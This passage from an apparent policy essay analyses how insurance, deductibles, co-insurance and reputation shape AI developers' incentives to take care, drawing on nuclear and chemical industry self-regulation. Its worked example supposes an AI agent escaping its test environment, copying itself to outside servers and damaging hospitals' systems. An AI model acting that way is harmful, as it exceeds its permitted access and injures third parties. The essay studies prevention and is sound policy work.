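Co-insurance also gives the developer a reason to limit the damage once it exceeds the deductible. If a faster shutdown would prevent $1 billion of further harm, having one ready saves the developer $200 million under 20% co-insurance but nothing under a deductible alone. An insurer could create the same $2.08 billion stake with a deductible of that size, but then the developer would have to pay for a $500 million accident entirely by itself, rather than paying $180 million with co-insurance. Most firms want protection from medium-sized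 losses, so they should find co-insurance easier to accept.

The *Negative Effects* memo recommends that the developer pay 10% to 20% of both damages and legal costs, on top of the deductible. It also proposes a grace period of two or three days after the developer detects a problem, during which the insurer would pay for emergency containment in full. Otherwise, a developer might delay containment because of the cost while the damage spread. The memo mainly addresses wasteful spending after an accident, such as bloated legal defences, and a share of that size may well be enough to restrain it.

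A percentage share of the loss may be too small to encourage prevention. In the worked example, a 10% share gives the developer a stake of $1.09 billion, and a 20% share gives it $2.08 billion. The developer spends nothing on precautions until its stake reaches $2.5 billion, which takes a share of about 24%, and it doesn't spend $35 million until its share is about half. These thresholds are specific to the example and aren't advice on where to set the percentage. But a developer that pays a fifth of the loss will generally pass up precautions that are worth their cost only to someone who pays all of it.

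Co-insurance also depends on the developer being able to pay its share. A company with $1 billion in assets couldn't pay a $2.08 billion share in full. The memo suggests backing deductibles with collateral, such as a bank's letter of credit, money in escrow or a guarantee from a parent company. Co-insurance could be backed the same way, but a start-up that had to set aside hundreds of millions of dollars would have that much less to spend on everything else, including safety.

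### Claims that arrive after the firm has gone

Some harms take years to become apparent. Workers breathed in asbestos fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, and the mass lawsuits came decades later. Similarly, a coding model could introduce the same subtle weakness into thousands of companies' software, and nobody might notice until an attacker found it eight years later.

The developer may no longer exist when the claims arrive. Trout points out that nobody is left to pay deductibles and co-payments if the insured firm has been wound up. This possibility weakens the incentive to take care from the start. If a developer thinks it has an even chance of still being in business when the claims arrive, a $100 million deductible affects its decisions only as much as a $50 million one it was sure to be around to pay, and even less if it cares more about money this year than money in eight years. Even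 if the company survives, the managers who chose the level of care may have left.

If the company closes, whether insurance still covers its victims depends on the wording of the policy. An occurrence-based policy covers incidents that happened while it was in force, however late the claim, so the insurer still owes its part of the loss. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during the policy period or an agreed extension, and a closed company won't renew it to cover later ones. Occurrence-based cover therefore protects victims better, but the insurer can't penalize carelessness in the usual way, by raising the premium, once the company is gone. Collateral held from the outset is one of the few arrangements that would let the insurer still collect the deductible. It would have to stay locked up for as long as claims could arrive, which is costly for a company that is quickly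 using up its cash.

### Whether a deductible is a remedy at all

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance-law scholars who doubt that insurers make good regulators, have a more basic objection. According to Trout, they see a deductible as the absence of insurance, not a cure for the moral hazard that insurance creates. A developer with a $100 million deductible is uninsured for the first $100 million of losses. It takes care to avoid those losses because it would pay for them itself, but the deductible makes it no more careful about the $9.9 billion that the insurer covers.

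In the stake formula, the deductible and the insured layer are separate terms, so raising the deductible does not make the premium respond to care. A larger deductible reduces moral hazard only by reducing the amount of insurance.

Trout grants that they have a point but thinks it is misleading. He argues that a small charge can have a disproportionately large effect on behavior. It may push someone over a threshold, or deter policyholders just enough to stop them from copying one another's carelessness. He cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different health plans in the 1970s. Some paid nothing for treatment, while others paid up to 95% of each bill until they reached a yearly cap. A reanalysis by Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein (2013) found that people who paid a quarter of their bills used roughly 30% less care, measured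 in dollars, than people who paid nothing.

The RAND experiment is good evidence that cost-sharing changes behaviour, but its results transfer poorly to rare catastrophes. Families faced the charge every time they thought about seeing a doctor, while a developer might face its deductible for a $10 billion accident once in fifty years, or never. The experiment also measured how much treatment people bought, mostly once they were already ill, whereas a developer has to decide how much to spend on precautions before anything has gone wrong. And the charges were large for the people paying them, with yearly caps of 5% to 15% of family income on most plans, while a $100 million deductible is less than 0.1% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026.

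However, Trout cites experiments by Jantsje Mol and colleagues, who found that moral hazard among individuals was weaker when the chance of a loss was very low. He suggests that people may not notice such risks at all. If insurance doesn't make people less careful because they were already ignoring the risk, a deductible can't restore any lost care, and it probably won't make them start thinking about the risk either. It's also unclear how far results from individuals apply to a company with a risk management department.

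I would put more weight on another route.

The developer pays the full cost of accidents below the deductible, and these small accidents are much more common than large ones. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance each year of a $50 million incident, such as an agent that deletes one customer's records. The loss is below the deductible, so the developer pays all of it, which averages $5 million a year. That is more than twice the $2 million a year it pays on average in deductibles for the catastrophe. If the precautions that prevent small incidents also prevent large ones, a modest deductible also provides some protection against catastrophe.

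The *Negative Effects* memo would strengthen this effect by applying a separate deductible to each new model release, so that every faulty release costs the developer money straight away. This would help prevent catastrophes only to the extent that they share causes with smaller incidents. Having more people watch the logs would probably catch both. But barriers against an agent copying itself to outside servers might never prevent a $50 million incident, in which case the deductible would give the developer almost no reason to build them. Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on a similar overlap. In the AXRP interview, he said that courts should award the most punitive damages in cases where preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

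### Where cover should begin

One solution to small deductibles is to make them as large as possible. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover to start only after an accident has used up all of the developer's own assets, to minimize moral hazard.

This fits Weil's wider view of insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance does little good without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. On this view, liability gives a developer a reason to take care as long as it has money to lose, and insurance is needed for harm beyond what the developer could pay for. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil adds that compulsory cover would put insurers' own capital behind their judgments of how risky a developer is.

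If the company with $5 billion in assets buys full cover above a $100 million deductible at a flat premium, it spends nothing on care. If cover instead starts at $5 billion and pays the next $5 billion, the company could still lose all its assets, so it spends $35 million a year on care and the chance of the accident is 1%. Victims collect the full $10 billion under both policies. The second policy also costs the company less, at about $135 million a year for care, premium and expected losses together, compared with $200 million for the first.

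Part of that advantage comes from buying less insurance. With a $5 billion layer that began at $100 million, the company would pay the same $5 billion in a $10 billion accident. The starting point itself matters for smaller accidents. In a $3 billion accident, the company would pay $100 million under the policy that starts low and the whole $3 billion under Weil's.

Trout replies in a footnote that moral hazard may not be the most important problem to minimise. Cover that starts only after a company's assets are gone does not prevent the company from failing, and fear of failure affects how much care a company takes in ways that the simple model misses. If those effects are larger than moral hazard, he argues, policymakers should first decide whether they want to shield developers from financial distress, and then choose where cover starts accordingly.

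Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), in which a company can go bankrupt because of an accident or because of weak profits. When accidents are the main threat, the company may take even more care than a fully solvent one would, because its owners also have future profits to lose. When weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead one to expect, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. He also cites studies that link low operating margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though he notes that tight budgets could explain those results in other ways.

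The first half of that model supports Weil's argument. Take a start-up with $1 billion in assets that its owners value at $6 billion. If an accident would destroy it, the owners have $6 billion at stake, which in the worked example is enough to justify spending about $44 million a year on care. A policy with a small deductible would rescue the company and remove that motive. The second half weakens his argument. A start-up that expects to run out of money next year has little future to protect. Leaving its few remaining assets exposed won't make it careful, and neither would a small deductible unless the insurer required precautions as a condition of cover. Trout shows that the best starting point could differ between companies, but doesn't estimate which effect is stronger among AI developers.

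He also doubts that sums of this size matter much to the people in charge. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but if he's right, it weakens the case for worrying about small deductibles as much as the case for Weil's remedy.

The dispute has little practical effect at present for the richest developers. If Anthropic's insurance paid out only after the company had spent the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026, cover would start at about $132 billion. Trout thinks a company can assemble at most $20 billion of insurance. Adding that much above the $132 billion would increase what victims could collect by only 15%, and the insurer would pay nothing towards a $10 billion accident.

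## A developer's own reputation as a reason to take care

A fully insured developer can still lose customers, engineers and investors after an accident, and an ordinary liability policy does not cover those losses. On this view, moral hazard is a smaller problem than it looks, because even a developer whose insurer would pay nearly all of a $10 billion bill has good reason to keep its agents contained.

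The stake formula includes this loss as R. Suppose the accident would cost the developer $3 billion in future profit, and it has full cover above a $100 million deductible at a flat premium. Its stake is then $3.1 billion, and it spends about $11 million a year on care. This is more than the zero it would spend with no reputation to protect, but far below the efficient $69 million. Without insurance, it would have $13 billion at stake and spend about $82 million.

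The table shows how the insured developer's care changes with the size of the reputational loss.

| Reputational loss | Stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident | Care plus average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | zero | 2% | $200 million |
| $2 billion | $2.1 billion | zero | 2% | $200 million |
| $3 billion | $3.1 billion | $11 million | 1.6% | $172 million |
| $5 billion | $5.1 billion | $36 million | 1% | $134 million |
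| $9.9 billion | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | $119 million |
| $20 billion | $20.1 billion | $104 million | 0.25% | $129 million |

In the last row the developer takes too much care, since the final $35 million prevents only $25 million of damage.

A loss of $9.9 billion is only 0.8% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued OpenAI in November 2026, so a slight drop in confidence would cancel the moral hazard completely, provided that it happened and that the developer expected it. For that, outsiders must be able to tell who was at fault, and the victims, or people who care about them, must have business they can take elsewhere. The loss should also grow with the harm, and no insurer should cover it.

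### Who takes their business away

Economists use share prices to estimate the cost of a lost reputation. In an event study, they measure how far a company's shares fall when bad news comes out, beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. They then subtract the fines, damages and clean-up bills the company has to pay. The remainder is roughly what investors expect it to lose because people no longer want to deal with it.

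Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to pollution, which mostly hurts people who buy nothing from the polluter. In a summary under the same title, the asset manager Mirova reports that they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported and 1.58% when the news was a formal charge. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the company's value, more than the average fall in its shares, which left little to attribute to reputation. Without the cases that first came to light at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier work by the same researchers on fraud, whose victims do trade with the company, attributed over 90% of the fall to reputation.

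The pollution result has held up. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced it and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either. They also found that average legal penalties had risen, but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them. Flammer (2012) found that share prices drop on news that a company has harmed the environment, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the pollution result, because the drop could reflect expected fines as easily as lost goodwill.

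The best evidence comes from Britain. Between 2001 and early 2011, the country's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it ended, and gave the exact fine and compensation. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors didn't have to guess at further legal costs. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies and weren't affected by leaks or other news. In 26 of them, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation explained only 0.31 percentage points of that, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31 points. In the other 14 cases, the harm fell on third parties, and the shares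 rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%, although the fines were somewhat larger relative to the company's value.

For a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 2.31% loss would be $29 billion, nearly three times the damage in the worked example. An insured developer would have more than enough reason to be careful if customers and investors reacted to an AI accident as they did to mis-selling, but almost none if they reacted as they did to harm to third parties. The 2.31% figure is probably too high for a company of this size, because Armour and colleagues found proportionally smaller losses at larger firms, and the largest in their sample was worth about £108 billion.

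The second figure may be too low. Half of the 14 third-party cases involved failures to report transactions properly and four involved weak checks against money laundering, which are very different from wrecking a hospital's records. An agent's escape would also give customers information about the product they are buying, whereas a chemical leak at a steelworks reveals little about the quality of its steel. A bank that uses a developer's agents would want to know why one of them had broken into other companies' servers, and it might drop the developer out of self-interest even if it did not care about the hospital.

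Data breaches show both patterns. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) found that when attackers took consumers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of the attack. Attacks that exposed no such information had no significant effect. Harm to outsiders can also lose a company money. Most of the people whose records Equifax lost in 2017 had never chosen to deal with it, since its paying customers are mainly lenders, but its shares fell by about a third in just over a week, wiping out some $6 billion. Part of that loss reflected fear of lawsuits and new laws, but it was several times the $1.4 billion that the breach eventually cost. The shares had recovered within about two years.

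Evidence on AI incidents is still thin. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average fall of 21%, but from only five US firms, so one or two very bad cases could account for most of it. Neither study shows how investors would react to an accident that hurt only outsiders.

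*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk, published between 2016 and 2025, to test whether a company's exposure to such news affected its share returns. The effect depended on the kind of risk, which is evidence that investors distinguish between AI risks. The paper is weaker evidence about reputation, because it studies news that affects many companies together, not how investors punish one company for its own accident.

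### Whether a worse accident costs more

Ideally, a developer would lose ten times as much reputation in a $10 billion accident as in a $1 billion one, but there is little evidence that reputational losses scale this way. In the British cases, the size of the fine and compensation did not predict the reputational loss. In the American pollution cases, share losses rose with the fine or damages but not with the cost of the clean-up, and the type of harm made no difference. Neither sample contains anything like an AI catastrophe. The average payment in Britain was about a quarter of one percent of the company's value, so we can't infer much from that study about how investors would respond to ruinous harm.

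Investors can also punish a company heavily for an error that hurts nobody. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language models, includes the promotional video in which Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong. The error contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value. Investors probably cared more about Google falling behind its competitors than about anyone's safety. A company that expects such a reaction has a strong reason to check its demonstrations.

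A reputational penalty that doesn't vary with the damage has the same weakness as a fixed deductible. If customers would leave after any escape, the developer gains nothing by limiting the damage. The penalty is also limited, since owners can't lose more than their company is worth. In the worked example, a fully insured start-up worth $2 billion would spend nothing on care even if the accident were certain to destroy its business.

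### Whether anyone finds out

Customers can't leave a developer over an accident they never hear about, or one they blame on somebody else. In the example, the hospitals know their servers have stopped working, but to connect that to a particular agent they would need technical evidence, much of it in the developer's own test logs. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out a similar problem with cyberattacks in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). If an attacker uses an AI model to find a weakness and write the code that exploits it, the victim may never learn that AI played any part.

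Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that involved misuse or malicious actors, the company behind the AI system was not identified. The public record must be missing more than these figures show, because the databases depend on press coverage and leave out incidents that journalists missed.

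Even when people know that AI was involved, they may blame the company that used it. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, Air Canada got the bad publicity. *RealHarm* identifies reputational damage as the most common harm to companies that run AI applications, partly because it includes only failures that became public. The company that built the underlying model may escape notice unless its business customers trace the fault to it and complain.

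Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents with the documents that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. In half of the cases, the companies didn't mention the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These incidents were all in the public databases, so leaving them out of filings didn't keep them secret. But the pattern of omissions suggests that companies pay attention to harms that could cost them money.

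A developer can also limit the reputational damage from an incident by issuing a vague warning in advance. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues finding that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Perhaps investors had already taken the risk into account, which is how disclosure should work. But if a general sentence about AI making mistakes has the same effect, the company has reduced its reputational loss without making anything safer. When a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after an incident, it left the passage unchanged or made only unspecific edits in about 88% of cases.

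### Which faults get fixed

Reputation can also lead a developer to work on the wrong problems. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may be better off weakening the reward for the measured one.

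An AI developer's customers are in the employer's position. They see outages, rude replies and deleted files, but not the barriers around a test environment. The developer in the last section has a 10% yearly chance of a $50 million incident in which an agent deletes a customer's records. Suppose the publicity would also cost it $200 million in lost business. Its expected loss from such incidents is then $25 million a year. Suppose also that the $10 billion accident, which hurts only outsiders, would cost it $1 billion in reputation on top of its $100 million deductible. With a 2% yearly chance of that accident, its expected loss is $22 million a year.

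The developer therefore has slightly more reason to worry about deleted files than about the catastrophe, even though the average yearly damage is $5 million from the files and $200 million from the catastrophe.

Holmström and Milgrom's problem arises when the visible work of protecting files and the hidden work of preventing a catastrophe compete for something scarce, such as the time of the few people who understand how the agents behave. Protecting files can then make the catastrophe more likely. If the developer can hire more engineers instead, it will do the visible work and leave the hidden work about where it was. Precautions that reduce both risks, such as watching the logs, avoid the conflict.

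Making a hidden risk visible can lead companies to work on reducing it. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. It also cites an audit that published error gaps in commercial AI systems, which the providers then narrowed. Both cases involved something outsiders could count, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an untested agent is to escaping.

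### Keeping the findings out of writing

Suppose an agent gets past its barriers and engineers stop it before it does any damage, so no one can sue. Publishing the details would warn other developers and show insurers how well the safeguards work, but it might frighten customers, so a developer that cares mainly about its reputation has a reason to say nothing.

The same thing has happened in cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff write that most organisations kept attacks quiet when the law didn't require a report, because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. When insurers began to sell cyber cover, they had trouble finding out how often attacks happened or what they cost.

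Insurance can add to the secrecy. After a breach, a cyber insurer often supplies a lawyer who oversees the technical investigation. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, because a court might later order the company to hand it over. Some also restrict who in the company may see the findings. This may well save the company and its insurer money in court, but the engineers who have to fix the weakness learn less about it, and the insurer loses evidence about which safeguards failed.

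An AI developer would face the same temptation after a serious accident even without insurance, since its own lawyers could give the same advice. Insurers make that advice routine. They also have reasons to want the opposite, because they will have to price the developer's next policy, but in cyber insurance they often seem to have put winning the current lawsuit first.

A legal duty to report could help. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff welcome it for that reason. But they note that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That is far smaller than a $3 billion loss of reputation, so the fine alone would not give a developer enough reason to reveal something it could hide.

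### Insuring the reputation itself

Insurers already cover some of the losses from a damaged reputation, although the argument that reputation keeps an insured developer careful assumes that it can't insure those losses. Many cyber policies pay for crisis costs, such as public-relations advisers, call centres and letters to people whose data has been stolen. Some also replace profit lost through bad publicity, usually for a set period and up to a separate limit.

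Small amounts of such cover would change little. If an insurer repaid $50 million of the $3 billion reputational loss at a flat premium, the developer in the example would cut its yearly spending on care by less than $1 million. With $600 million of cover, its stake would fall to $2.5 billion and it would spend nothing on care. But $600 million is twelve times the highest limit reported for specialist AI policies. Insurers have good reason to offer much less than that, because they would struggle to prove how many customers had left because of an accident rather than for a better model.

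Crisis services may matter more than the payments. A skilled public-relations firm might keep customers who would otherwise have left. This would lower R and weaken the developer's incentive to take care, just as refunding the lost profit would. But some crisis spending also helps the victims, and it would be a mistake to discourage that kind to keep R high. For example, a hospital that hears quickly about an escaped agent can disconnect its systems.

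### A policy as proof of safety

Insurance could strengthen the reputational incentive if customers treated it as a sign of quality. Trout argues that insurers are well placed to vouch for a product's safety because they are outsiders with their own money at risk. Car insurers, for example, fund a research institute that publishes crash ratings, which buyers can use to compare cars.

A rating of that kind is more informative than an insurance policy alone. Most drivers have to carry insurance, so nobody takes a policy as proof of good driving. An AI developer's policy would be better evidence of care if insurers regularly turned careless developers away. Cyber insurers have often relied on questionnaires, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that most premiums depend on a customer's revenue or industry. A company can therefore get a policy without showing that its defences work.

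A policy with a low limit leaves the insurer with little at risk in a catastrophe, and the policy may exclude catastrophes altogether. Customers who see "insured" on a developer's website are unlikely to know the limit or the exclusions. If the policy reassures them and they stop asking questions, a careless developer keeps business it would otherwise have lost. Publishing the limit, the exclusions and the premium would make customers less likely to be wrongly reassured.

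### Accidents that hurt customers

Reputation is more likely to make a developer careful when the victims are its customers. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that, for widely sold products, reputation may make much of liability law unnecessary. Buyers avoid products they think are dangerous, and regulators set minimum standards, so manufacturers would have strong reasons to take care even if nobody could sue. They also estimated that getting a dollar to a victim through a lawsuit costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They looked at light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found little evidence that liability had made them safer.

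John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had underestimated how much lawsuits improve safety. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because it gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer to account. Lawsuits can also uncover defects that buyers and regulators then act on, so the market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell rely on can come partly from the liability system they want to cut back.

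Later theory, which Trout reviews, falls between the two. The less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm's reputation can make up for some of the missing information, but it works less well when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. Competition can also lead to too much care if rivals with similar products use safety improvements to compete for customers. In most of these models, some liability still helps. Trout concludes that insurance has limited scope to raise or lower care for product accidents because market forces already influence it so much.

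An AI developer's reputation gives it the most reason to prevent frequent faults. A company that uses a coding agent every day soon learns how often it breaks things, and can try a competitor's. If its contract caps what it can claim, it may have little other recourse. Reputation is a weaker reason to prevent rare disasters, even when customers are the victims. Even a careless developer would probably go many years without one, so its customers would usually see a clean record and have no reason to leave.

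The case for relying on the law is much stronger when the victims are outsiders. In a VoxEU column about their British results, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers or investors. But if courts doubled the damages that a developer owed to the hospitals, and its insurer still covered everything above $100 million at a flat premium, the developer would have no more to lose than before. A regulatory fine would have more effect where the law bars insurers from paying it.

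## Reputation shared by the whole industry

Shared reputation is the public's trust in an industry as a whole. One firm's accident can damage it for every firm, because customers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one may lose trust in both.

The economist Jean Tirole built the first formal model of collective reputation. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a draft of that work, defines a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. This reputation matters only when outsiders see part of what each member does. If they saw everything, they would judge each member on its own record, and if they saw nothing, no member would gain by behaving well. In Tirole's main example, corruption, honest newcomers to a corrupt group meet suspicion they haven't earned, so they gain little from honesty and many become corrupt too. One bad period can therefore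 damage a group long after the people responsible have left, while a short crackdown has no lasting effect. The published version (Tirole, 1996) also works out when a group can rebuild its reputation.

### Why each developer counts only part of the loss

Suppose the $10 billion accident also costs the AI industry $30 billion in lost trust, split equally among five developers. The developer that caused the accident loses $6 billion of that, and its four rivals lose the other $24 billion. That developer has no financial reason to count its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend on precautions. This is a free-rider problem, because each developer benefits from the others' precautions whether or not it pays for its own.

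The table uses the same accident curve as before. "Full cover" means a flat-premium policy that pays everything above a $100 million deductible.

| Insurance | Trust loss the developer counts | Stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own $6 billion | $16 billion | $93 million | 0.31% |
| None | The industry's $30 billion | $40 billion | $139 million | 0.13% |
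| Full cover | Its own $6 billion | $6.1 billion | $45 million | 0.82% |
| Full cover | The industry's $30 billion | $30.1 billion | $124 million | 0.17% |

Developers free-ride even without insurance. An uninsured developer spends $93 million a year, although the five together would want it to spend $139 million. Full cover adds moral hazard by removing the developer's direct loss. Its fifth of the lost trust is then nearly its only reason to spend, and its spending falls to $45 million.

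Whether $139 million is also the right amount for society depends on whether the lost trust was justified. If one developer's mistake leads people to give up a useful technology, they lose out too. But if they had trusted AI too much, losing some of that trust may do them good, and the efficient amount would be closer to the $69 million that the $10 billion of damage justifies.

If all five insured developers agreed to raise their spending from $45 million to $124 million, each would be about $117 million a year better off, mostly because its rivals would have fewer accidents. But a developer that secretly went back to $45 million would gain another $40 million, so the agreement would need inspections or some other way to catch cheating.

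Trout points out that developers could make a similar mistake even if they cared only about the public good. Suppose each of the five independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous agent to be safe. The chance that at least one releases it is then 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Sharing test results before release might help, but higher penalties would do little, because no developer is neglecting safety.

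### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) notes that shares in electric utilities fell across the country. Opposition from the public and regulators cut the whole industry's profits and slowed its growth. The founding chairman of the industry's new safety body later said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

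That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says it was created because a panel set up by President Carter recommended it. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill put more weight on self-interest. It wrote that an industry's reputation can depend on its "lowest-performing members", in a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

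INPO inspects plants, grades them and recommends changes. In 2011 it was visiting 66 sites with 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It relies mainly on peer pressure, and its board consists entirely of utility executives. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites this case as evidence of INPO's power.

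The operators also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect its premiums. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks higher premiums or the loss of its cover, as well as embarrassment in front of its peers.

Protecting a shared reputation can also mean hiding bad news. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both began to come out. Trout writes that the two companies settled abruptly because other plant owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The settlement may have protected the industry's image, but it also kept more evidence of what had gone wrong from coming out at trial.

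The safety record since the accident is good. US power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years before it, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. Meltdowns are so rare that more common faults are a better measure of safety, and those fell too. By the industry's own figures, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. There have still been serious lapses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO and the federal regulator were inspecting the plant.

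Government regulation could explain much of the improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements after the accident, and it could close a plant that INPO had failed to persuade. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, considered it highly successful. But he called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). He also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Operators were also gaining experience over the same years. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and it's hard to say how much INPO contributed.

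### The operator was already insured

Sceptics of regulation by insurers point out that the operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when the accident happened. Its investor-owned insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results, which is most of what proponents want an AI insurer to do.

Trout concedes that the sceptics have a point, but notes that nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the insurer. He thinks the history suggests that mutuals work better than investor-owned insurers, especially when firms share a reputation. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to press careless members to improve, and they know the business well enough to spot carelessness.

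The nuclear case is weak evidence for that comparison. NEIL started at about the same time as INPO and the stricter federal rules, so its ownership is only one of several things that changed. American Nuclear Insurers also covers a different kind of loss, harm to outsiders, while NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages. A utility has plenty of reasons to protect a reactor worth billions, whoever owns its insurer, but an AI developer whose agent damages a hospital's servers may suffer no damage to its own.

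### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

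In 1989 the industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check. By the time King and Lenox wrote in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

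King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, were dirtier than comparable companies that did not, and they improved no faster. In some tests members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They argue that membership may have hidden poor performers by making them look like everyone else.

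Even so, the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations changed over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The fall was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its value.

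The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Other companies benefited whether they had joined or not, so Responsible Care had a free-rider problem of its own. Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving the public more information, through plant tours, contact with local officials and a quick, coordinated response to accidents. Together, the results for emissions and share prices suggest that an industry can repair its reputation without cleaning up its members. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can work on how people see a problem instead of fixing it.

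Later research complicates that conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

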